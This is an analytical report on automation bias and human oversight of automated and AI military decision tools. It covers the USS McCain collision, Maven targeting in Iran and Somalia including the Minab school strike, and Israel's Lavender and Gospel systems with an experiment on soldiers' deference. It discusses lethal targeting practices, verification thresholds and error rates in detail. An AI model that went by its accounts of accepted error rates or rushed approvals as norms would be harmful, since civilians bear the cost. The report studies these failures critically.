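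Normal accidents theory describes the final three minutes well, when small changes combined faster than anyone could understand them. It is less convincing on whether the accident was unavoidable. The designers had deliberately allowed any station to take the steering in backup manual, so the interaction surprised only the crew. The tight coupling was also partly Sanchez's choice. He had rejected senior officers' advice to bring a larger, specially qualified team to the bridge in good time, and he rearranged the controls with other ships close by. The same mistake would probably have been harmless in open water.

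Ding's best evidence is how crews used the system before the collision. Operators told Navy investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and ignored fault messages because the display was so hard to interpret. The people modernising the system had not consulted the Navy's specialists in human factors, the study of how equipment suits its users. More training would not have removed the known hazards in the touch screen and display.

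The NTSB agreed that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, but left the screen out of its statement of probable cause. The board listed three contributing factors: the bridge team had lost track of the situation, had been steering in backup manual mode, and had not followed the emergency procedures for lost steering, which included warning nearby ships. The shipping news site gCaptain, which is scathing about the bridge system, acknowledges that the system ran for years without a major incident. The design therefore seems to have been dangerous mainly in combination with a tired, untrained crew and a crowded strait. Investigators could establish that either training or a better console might have prevented the collision, but they can't tell from one accident which would prevent more collisions across the fleet.

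### Changes to the controls

After the collision the Navy surveyed its crews, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens. In August 2019 it announced that it would replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, starting in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*. A pair of levers lets a sailor feel whether the throttles are together, so the change addresses the mismatch between the propellers. It does less to prevent the confusion over steering that also contributed to the accident, because the helmsman cannot tell from a throttle lever that someone else has the steering.

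Ding wrote that he had seen no evidence that operators would take part in the redesign. But their survey answers had influenced the choice of controls, which is a form of the feedback he recommends. That feedback came roughly a decade after the Navy announced the original contract in 2008.

The NTSB's press release *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* summarises its recommendations, which cover the choice of steering mode, training in transfers between all the bridge stations, and rest standards for crews. The Navy also told its ships to broadcast their identity and position in busy waters, which *McCain* had not been doing. This helps other ships react even when a crew has lost control of its own. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) counted more than 100 reforms in place by August 2019. The count does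 not measure whether crews can now transfer steering correctly. The Navy could test this by having tired crews do it in a simulator in heavy traffic.

Professional Mariner reports that Sanchez pleaded guilty to negligence in 2018. But Ding points out that nobody responsible for developing the software was held to account, although the Navy's review had criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators.

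### The Kabul airlift

Ding chose the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 as a case in which the military had developed software differently. As the Taliban took over Afghanistan, the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of the city's airport in 17 days. Planners assigned arrival and departure times with a tool from Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit. Its engineers build software in short cycles, showing each version to users and revising it. The programme that Kessel Run replaced went to Lockheed Martin in 2006, and its developers still had little contact with users a decade after the Air Force set the requirements.

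The evacuation involved 2,627 flights, more missions than the tool was meant to handle, so the tool began to have trouble loading. Engineers made several fixes within 12 hours, trying each change in a separate copy of the system while liaison officers passed on what the planners needed. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, thinks this would have been impossible if users had first seen the software in a single final release.

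The mission went well, but it is weaker evidence about operator error than the *McCain* collision. The planners could see that the tool was not loading, whereas the helmsman could not see that his neighbour was controlling the steering. Rapid repair works best on faults that users notice and report. There was also no similar airlift using software from a waterfall process for comparison, and Beachkofski had an interest in the result. A supporter of the high-reliability school could also cite the case, since the engineers learned quickly from a failure and deferred to the people doing the work.

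Because updates can make earlier training obsolete, continuous updating suits changes that don't affect the operator's task. Moving a button or changing what a mode means is riskier. Ding limits his claim to one mission with moderate stakes, in which a planning mistake might have left an aircraft without fuel and forced it to land in a country that would not take its passengers. He doubts that continuous updates are the best approach for nuclear command and control.

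### Experiments on complexity

In accidents, complexity can't be separated from fatigue, bad luck and poor supervision, so experiments are a useful source of evidence. Most come from medicine. Human factors researchers had generally believed that automation bias occurs only when people do several things at once, but Lyell and Coiera's review found it in single tasks too. These tasks typically involved diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a display, and the machine's answer was hard to check. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias is associated with mental load, and suggested reducing that load. However, few of the studies they reviewed reported a statistical test against people working without the machine, so the evidence is only suggestive, and people may have made some of the errors anyway.

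Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues included that comparison in an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe drugs for nine imaginary patients. One drug in each case was dangerous for that patient. Simple cases contained six pieces of information, including three drugs to prescribe, and complex ones contained 17, including eight drugs. In some cases the students had no warning software, in some the software warned them correctly, and in others it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and instructed them to always check the alerts against a built-in drug reference.

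| What students did | Simple cases | Complex cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the dangerous drug, without software | 46% | 48% |
| Missed it, with correct software | 8% | 9% |
| Missed it, when the software was wrong | 79% | 75% |
| Withheld a safe drug, without software | 3% | 13% |
| Withheld it, after a false alarm | 69% | 64% |

Wrong software caused many omission and commission errors, but complexity did not increase them. These errors were slightly less common in complex cases than in simple ones, but the differences were well within chance. Interruptions had no clear effect on automation bias either.

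This result does not fit the review's conclusion. Lyell and colleagues suspect that their cases did not differ enough in difficulty, since students without software missed nearly half the dangerous drugs even in the simple cases. They also chose a sample size to detect differences of at least 25 percentage points between students with wrong software and those with none, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of complexity.

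Alternatively, the experiment may have changed the wrong kind of complexity. A false alarm identified the drug and gave direct access to the reference, so checking it took about the same effort whether the patient had three drugs or eight. That would explain why commission errors did not increase. The explanation is weaker for omission errors, because a student whose software raised no alert had to look up every drug, and the complex cases had more than twice as many. The omission result is therefore evidence against a simple link between complexity and automation bias.

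Other findings are just as mixed. Lyell and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which people monitored either gauges with marked danger zones or raw numbers whose limits they had to remember. Performance was worse with the raw numbers. In a study of family doctors by Goddard and colleagues, however, harder cases reduced the doctors' accuracy when they worked without software but did not increase commission errors. An earlier review by Goddard and colleagues, summarised by Ethical Psychology (2026), lists task complexity, workload and time pressure among the influences on automation bias. These studies provide stronger support for removing needless mental work from a display than for a general rule that complex tasks make people trust machines more.

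Making a check easy may not be enough either. Some people in earlier experiments looked at all the information they needed and still accepted a wrong answer, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". An instructor who only confirms that trainees opened the right screen would miss this error.

Expertise seems to protect people from following wrong AI suggestions, but only partly, and perhaps only when checking them depends on skilled judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very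 experienced readers. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in ordinary use, because the first ten suggestions built trust and the later ones were wrong unusually often.

None of these participants was operating a weapon or working in a crew. The experiments also tested the difficulty of checking an answer, not the hidden interactions between settings that misled the crew of *McCain*.

The same review raises the concern that fluent, confident text from newer AI may make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. This is plausible because well-written reasons can make an answer feel as if someone has already checked it. But the review found no study that tested this directly.

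### AI and decisions to use force

In *Technology and tactics*, Assaad and Williams (2026) extend the argument about complexity to a government's decision about whether to use force at all. They reason from a hypothetical system and have no measurements of a real one. They say they know of no government that uses AI decision-support systems for this decision, except indirectly through intelligence work.

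One imaginary system has three groups of models. The first looks for signs of escalation, such as missile launches, in data from many sensors. The second searches intelligence reports, media and transcripts for anything unusual. Both contribute to a threat analysis, which goes to the leader and to the third group, which proposes military strategies. The leader also has human advisers and is free to ignore the system.

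Assaad and Williams see three sources of complexity in such a system: its parts depend on one another, so an error in one can spread; the software is becoming more capable; and developers are building and adopting it quickly and on a large scale. Because the parts depend on one another, a leader might take the system's proposed strategies as confirmation of the threat it identified, when the strategies rest on the same analysis. Two independent analyses that are each wrong one time in ten will both be wrong only one time in a hundred, but if the second builds on the first, both may be wrong nearly one time in ten. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 may have made a similar mistake by counting the missing IFF reply twice.

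A sailor could in principle learn all 60 combinations on *McCain*, but nobody can list the situations to which a learned model might respond differently, so counting states is not much use here. For a leader, a more useful measure is how much work it takes to trace a recommendation back to evidence that does not depend on the model. Assaad and Williams add that realistic tests may be impossible until a government has made its decision and seen the consequences. That is probably true of the whole system, but staff could test parts of it in an exercise. For example, an instructor could insert one false launch report and see whether anyone notices that both the warning and the proposed response depend on it.

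## Maven and AI planning tools in United States service

The US military already uses a system that resembles the one Assaad and Williams imagined. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sensors, suggests targets and proposes ways to strike them. Commanders use it for decisions during a war rather than the decision to start one. Parts of it rely on machine learning, so it should be a better guide to AI than Aegis or Patriot, but there is much less public evidence about it.

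### From drone footage to a proposed strike

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, had two main parts, according to *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the casualty monitor Airwars (Shabibi, 2026). The first was a set of computer vision models trained on large amounts of drone video and other imagery to identify objects such as vehicles. The second was a single display for data from drones, satellites, radar and text, which became the Maven Smart System. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests about the work, and Palantir replaced it.

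For a moving target, the process might start when a detection model marks a possible vehicle in a video and the software places it on a shared map beside radar signals and electronic communications. Staff judge what it is and whether they may attack it. Maven then helps to plan the strike, and a commander decides whether to go ahead. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's role in planning strikes in Iran at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Stanley said it identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target and generated courses of action, including attack routes and munitions. Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the system, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti,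 2026).

A fixed building that analysts entered in a target database years ago can reach a strike list without any detection model examining it.

A 2019 incident in Syria shows how little a correct detection may establish. While US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi's source for Maven's role in the attack is *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

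The US military introduced Maven's computer vision to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. It used Maven on a much larger scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day and that US forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days. The article attributes the suggestions to Claude, which is hard to reconcile with Albergotti's account that Claude mainly summarised documents and that language models were far from being able to make targeting decisions.

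According to a widely reported comparison, about 20 people using Maven can do targeting work that took more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison measures how many staff a headquarters needs to process targets, not how many of the targets are correct, and it largely leaves out the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists before a war.

Software that speeds up making a target list does not automatically speed up checking it, so a headquarters that cuts staff to match the time saved on making the list may leave too few people to check it. Suppose, for illustration, that checking one target against recent imagery takes half an hour. Checking 1,000 targets then takes 500 hours of work, which is 15 minutes each for 2,000 people but 25 hours each for 20. Staff can do much of this checking before a war starts.

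Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may well do better. These figures measure object recognition, so they cannot be used to work out what share of the targets suggested in Iran were wrong.

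### What learned systems add to the difficulty

CSET groups the limits of AI decision-support systems into scope, data, and human-machine interaction. Each can lead operators acting in good faith to make a different kind of mistake.

Scope includes changes in conditions. A staff might rely on a detector that finds trucks well in clear desert air, keep using it in fog, and assume the road is empty because the screen shows no trucks. This would be an omission error, and an enemy can cause it deliberately. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

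CSET also warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators. An officer might use a tool that ranks targets by importance as though it also confirmed that each was still a military site. The tool could rank the entries in its database sensibly without giving the officer any evidence that they were current.

Skewed data can mislead even when every detection is accurate. If drones have spent a month over one valley, the map will show more enemy activity there than in the next valley, where nobody has looked. A planner may wrongly assume the second valley has few enemies because the map shows little activity there, and send a convoy through it.

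Scarce data affects predictions most. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behavior. Software can estimate a missile's flight time well, but there have been too few comparable battles to estimate reliably whether an enemy brigade will retreat. A commander misuses the tool by trusting "70% likely to retreat" as much as the flight time because both appear on one screen.

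Part of the danger with language models is that their summaries can hide weaknesses in the evidence. For example, an officer might ask for a summary of 40 reports on a building. If the summary states that two sources confirm the building is a headquarters, but one report merely repeats the other, an officer who reads only the summary will count one piece of evidence as two. Reading the original reports would reveal the mistake, but the officer asked for a summary to avoid reading them.

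Some of these errors are easier to train for than others. Instructors can show operators a detector's test results in different weather, or teach planners to ask where the drones have flown. Teaching them to spot a false summary is harder, since it may look exactly like a true one. The practical defence is probably to require that someone open the underlying reports for any claim a strike depends on, and to provide enough staff to do it. CSET also proposes requiring operators in lethal operations to pass an examination.

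### Plans that nobody can check in advance

Proposed plans are harder to check than detections. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, notes that operators can in principle verify whether an object is an enemy vehicle and retrain a model that gets it wrong. They can't check a plan the same way by looking at its outcome, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have relied on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, such as what an enemy intends, which do not.

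In the US Air Force's DASH trials, AI proposes battle plans to operators. It is much easier to measure how quickly a plan appears than to establish whether it is good. Experienced officers could grade the plans without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them, which would remove one source of bias. But they could overlook the same flaws as the operators, and they would still be guessing how a real enemy would respond.

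Some parts of a plan, however, are puzzles with answers that staff can check, such as whether an aircraft has enough fuel, whether the munitions are in stock and whether two units will be in each other's way. Training could teach staff to separate these facts from the plan's assumptions about the enemy, so that they do not judge the whole plan sound just because it passes every check on fuel and timing.

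Pfaff also cites an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching it closely. People are plausibly more likely to miss any given error from a reliable tool, but fewer errors may still get through in total. Suppose one tool is wrong in 20% of cases and wary operators catch half the errors, so 10% of its outputs are uncaught errors. Another tool is wrong in only 2% of cases, but its complacent operators catch just a tenth of the errors, so 1.8% of its outputs are uncaught errors. The second tool is much safer for the same number of decisions. But if commanders use it for ten times as many decisions, 18 errors will get through for every ten that would have with the first tool.

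Pfaff proposes judging whether the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures suits the situation, and revising it as results come in. This makes sense for a long campaign, in which planners can learn from a poor estimate and improve the next one. It offers less protection when a single decision, such as ordering a missile strike on a building, is irreversible.

### The school in Minab

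On the first day of the war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

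The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis that dates the wall between them to 2013–2016. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the separation in 2015, with separate entrances by early 2016. The New York Times (2026) reviewed satellite images that also showed a painted sports field, blue and pink walls, and no trace of the old watchtowers.

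An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the military's official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, adds that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. The entry still had the Defense Intelligence Agency's code for a military target when it reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

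Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported for CNN that senior commanders went ahead despite database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly outdated. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Harici, a Turkish news site, adds that the system would add a target to a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. If so, the approval step worked as designed but did not stop commanders from going ahead on outdated intelligence.

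Bypassing those warnings resembles algorithm aversion in its outcome, but the sources describe haste rather than distrust. It is unclear how informative the warnings were. If much of the intelligence on Iran was old, the same warning would have appeared on many genuine military sites, and commanders may have come to see it as routine. That would help explain the decision, but a warning that applies to many targets is still a reason to check them.

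### What part Maven played

The use of Maven in the war does not show that AI chose the school by mistake. In March 2026, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built and maintained the target list. They argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since computer vision is good at comparing old and new satellite images. Human reviewers normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can request such a comparison if something seems odd, but it is unclear whether anyone did. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that a chatbot such as Claude was apparently not decisive in selecting the target.

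In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary of their account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, some of the staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

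These accounts are compatible. People left a false entry in a database, and Maven passed it on as a recommendation. Staff may then have assumed that because the entry was on the list, a person or some part of the software had checked it. The public reports do not indicate that a detection model examined the school and mistook it for a military building. If staff were waiting for an alert that Maven was never built to give, they made an omission error because they misunderstood the system's scope.

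Palantir's answer may accurately describe its product, but it does not settle who was at fault. Users who see a tidy list of recommended targets can easily assume that the software has tested the entries. Whoever designs or manages such a system should either add that test or make it obvious that there is none. Parasuraman and Riley would probably have called a failure to do so "abuse", their term for automation introduced without enough regard for its users.

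The reported warnings that the intelligence was old are harder to reconcile with the fact that some staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a good sign. Perhaps they were looking at a different screen from the commanders who bypassed the warnings. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, said that the intelligence agencies build their target databases on Maven, which makes the boundary between the systems less clear. If the warnings appeared in Maven, the staff were right about what it could do, and the fault lies mainly with those who overrode it. If the warnings appeared only at an earlier stage, the staff needed to know that Maven did not carry them forward. Investigators could settle this by reconstructing what each person saw, as Fogarty's team did with the tapes from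 *Vincennes*.

Several other checks could have caught the false entry:

| Check | What reports describe | What remains unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine review of the target entry | People reviewed the building several times | Why nobody corrected the entry |
| Warnings about old intelligence | Senior commanders bypassed them | Who saw them, and on which screen |
| Optional vetting of the intelligence | Central Command reviewed its targets before the war | Whether it used this extra step |
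| Assessment by civilian-harm specialists | They did not assess the site | Whether they would have found the school |

A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the optional vetting would be unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the civilian-harm specialists were scarce because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their teams by 90%. Their work included listing places not to strike, such as schools.

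A specialist who searched outside the military's own records would have had a good chance of finding the school. According to Albergotti, Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Having more officials read the same database entry added almost no protection, because they all relied on one old judgement.

### Training, and an unpublished inquiry

The reporting on Minab includes little about how Central Command trained its Maven users. If some of them expected the software to flag old intelligence, a short exercise could have corrected that expectation. An instructor could put an outdated entry into a practice database, let it reach the list of recommended targets without an alert, and ask trainees to find it. But a lesson on what Maven does and doesn't check would not have helped commanders who had seen the warnings and chosen speed. They needed orders requiring verification before approval,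 and enough people to do it.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. A headquarters that lacks targeting expertise cannot make up for it with a course on AI, because staff need to know what adequate support for a target looks like before they can question a target that lacks it. Bainbridge had described the same problem in control rooms, where automation takes over the routine work through which people used to gain their skill.

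The Pentagon's findings could have answered some of these questions. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, according to lawmakers, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections. Cohen's sources said Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews. They also said that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official disputed the implication, telling CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and that the failures went back years.

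Secrecy also hinders training. Hakimzadeh wanted the *Gettysburg* report to circulate widely in the Navy, but very few people had access to the Minab interviews, though Cohen's sources said the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes against Iran. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That was his assessment rather than a finding, and confirming it would reveal little, because the main uncertainty is what that person had checked.

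Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 similarly warned about AI targeting in general, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Albergotti had found in March that neither the military nor Palantir showed any wish to remove people altogether, but a person can remain in the process and still have no time to examine a target. A rule limiting the number of targets each officer could approve in an hour would address the warning more directly than a promise to keep a human in the process.

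### Somalia before and after Maven

The Minab strike alone cannot show whether AI makes such errors more or less common. Airwars tried to answer that question with data from Somalia, where US special forces began using Maven's computer vision at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017. The models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts.

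Airwars compared alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, to which the deaths per strike are a simple addition:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
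| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose threefold largely because there were more strikes. Had each strike still killed 0.39 civilians on average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

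Even the remaining difference is uncertain. It compares about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) with about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the true risk had not changed and strikes were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. A few strikes with many victims can also change the average number of deaths considerably.

The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Looser rules would probably produce both more strikes and more deaths per strike, which is the pattern Airwars found. The change came about nine months before Maven, so Airwars' "before" period mixes strikes under the old and new rules. In a month-by-month count, a jump in the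 spring of 2017 would point to the policy, while one that began only in 2018 would make AI or some other cause more plausible.

The count of deaths is also uncertain. Airwars relies largely on local reports and grades their quality. Its *US Forces in Somalia*, which covers the campaign since 2007, estimated that US actions had killed 91 to 167 civilians, while the US military had confirmed five deaths. Hiiraan Online cautions that a report blaming unnamed "international partners" might refer to another force fighting in Somalia. Such errors could create a rise in the count if local reporting improved or other countries began to strike more often, but not if the errors stayed constant.

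Shabibi fairly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, since the figures show no sign of a reduction. However, the figures do not establish that Maven increased harm either. The article says that other factors contributed and that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases.

Adjusting for the number of strikes does not fully solve the problem, because AI may have affected that number. If Maven helped staff find more targets, some of the additional strikes resulted from its use, and comparing deaths per strike would miss that effect. To separate the effects of AI from those of policy, researchers would need to know which strikes began with a Maven detection and how people checked them. The Pentagon rarely discloses even whether it used AI in a strike.

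## Israeli soldiers tested on a copy of a targeting system

Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists far more about how people checked AI-suggested targets in Gaza than the Pentagon has disclosed about Maven. Their accounts conflict, which led three researchers to test whether soldiers defer to a machine that recommends a strike.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two main targeting systems after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel mainly suggests buildings, tunnels and rocket sites as targets. Lavender gives individual Palestinians a score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. According to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed their address or phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. A former IDF chief of staff said that analysts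 produced about 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel was introduced, and that the Gospel generated 100 a day.

### Twenty seconds or five hours

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call published a report based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. As quoted in Longreads (2024), the report says that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. One officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. According to the report, the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong.

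In a statement quoted by The Conversation, the IDF replied that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the IDF's stated goal is a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's. Such a match is good evidence only if the analyst reaches a conclusion before seeing the Gospel's recommendation.

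The Post's investigation, published late in 2024, found that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Post in concluding that the reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. The first conclusion has less support than the second. The Post also spoke to a soldier who said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division had sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's output. Another source said that at certain times they only had to confirm that the target was male, which can be done in 20 seconds. Practice may have varied between units and over time.

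### Errors that commanders had accepted

Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender identification. The IDF cut this to one when the war began. Suppose, for illustration, that Lavender flags 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and that each independent source confirms a false identification one time in five. Requiring two sources would leave four of the 100 errors, requiring one would leave 20, and requiring none would leave all 100. An analyst who followed the one-source rule perfectly would still approve five times as many wrong targets as one who followed the old rule.

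The policy is at fault for the additional errors. An analyst who knows that one identification in ten is wrong, and approves because commanders have accepted that rate, has not misjudged the system. Teaching the analyst Lavender's error rate would not prevent these errors, because the analyst already knows it. The analyst may still be legally or morally responsible for knowingly accepting the risk.

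The same applies to the score at which the army permits a strike. In The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025), a former British army officer said that Israeli target officers were content with an 80% probability that a person was a militant. If the scores are accurate, one in five people at exactly that score is not a militant, however carefully the analyst reads the screen. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* warns that a low enough threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. Commanders also decide how many bystanders a strike may kill. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, put the limit at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member. The IDF says that its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict and that its AI tools have reduced harm to civilians.

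*Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, an article on the law of targeting, observes that legal discussion of how to verify AI-suggested targets has focused on operators' time, knowledge and biases. This makes it easy to overlook the people who decide how much verification to require.

Other problems in the Post's account are closer to unintentional misuse. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so even a well-trained commander could not take the source into account when deciding how much to trust the finding.

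One soldier's unit used software to estimate what share of an area's residents remained, by dividing the number of phones connected to a nearby tower by the usual population. A building with an estimated occupancy of 25% or less showed green, which was enough for a commander to consider bombing it. If 1,000 people normally live in a district and 200 phones connect, the estimate is 20%. But if only half the people present have a working phone, 400 people are there and the true figure is 40%. The count also left out children without phones. A short lesson on how the estimate was made could have corrected a commander who misunderstood green to mean "nearly empty".

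### The replica and its results

Some legal scholars have warned that systems like these could turn officers into passive recipients of a machine's output (including Dorsey and Bo, 2025, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*). Shereshevsky (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, objects in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that writers repeat this warning without evidence from targeting decisions. Shereshevsky set out to collect such evidence with the political scientist Michael Gross and with Ryan Shandler, who works on cybersecurity at Georgia Tech.

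*Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, 2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, reports two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and used the replica in both experiments. Participants read about a possible strike and decided whether to approve it. The intelligence came from the AI system for some participants and from human analysts for others. The expected harm to civilians also varied between scenarios.

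The researchers' University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, set out two possibilities in advance. Soldiers might defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or they might prefer people because of AI's limitations and uncertainty about who would answer for its mistakes.

The soldiers were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. The researchers call this algorithm aversion and found no evidence of automation bias. One plausible reason for the larger gap in high-harm cases is that soldiers who expect to defend a decision would rather have relied on a colleague, who can answer questions and share the blame.

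The second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each scenario, according to a reader who summarised the paper's figures in the comments on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky writes that the added detail eliminated the gap between the AI and human versions. According to the paper's more cautious abstract, explanations reduced the aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation.

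The same reader notes that approval was also higher among men, political conservatives and participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary. Lessons on how AI works would not address any of these influences, although they may affect the people being bombed as much as the source of the intelligence does.

The finding of "no automation bias" comes from comparing trust in a machine with trust in people. It does not show whether soldiers relied on the machine too much, which depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose that only half of all recommendations are sound, and that soldiers approve 70% of those from people and 60% of those from AI. They would trust the AI less than their colleagues but still too much. A headquarters could approve both kinds of recommendation without scrutiny and still show no automation bias by this measure.

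Conversely, "aversion" may be the wrong word for preferring human analysts, which is sensible if the AI is less accurate than they are. The Post reported that an internal audit had found one of the IDF's language-processing tools less accurate than a human officer. Soldiers who are slower to approve a strike that may kill many civilians could also be showing ordinary caution, particularly if they can't see the basis for the recommendation.

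### Why more approvals need not mean better decisions

If soldiers approve more AI-recommended strikes after seeing an explanation, they may be making better use of good advice, or the explanation may have made bad advice more convincing. Counting approvals cannot distinguish the two. Imagine 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are wrong:

| | Sound strikes approved | Wrong strikes approved | Total approved |
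| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 76 | 4 | 80 |

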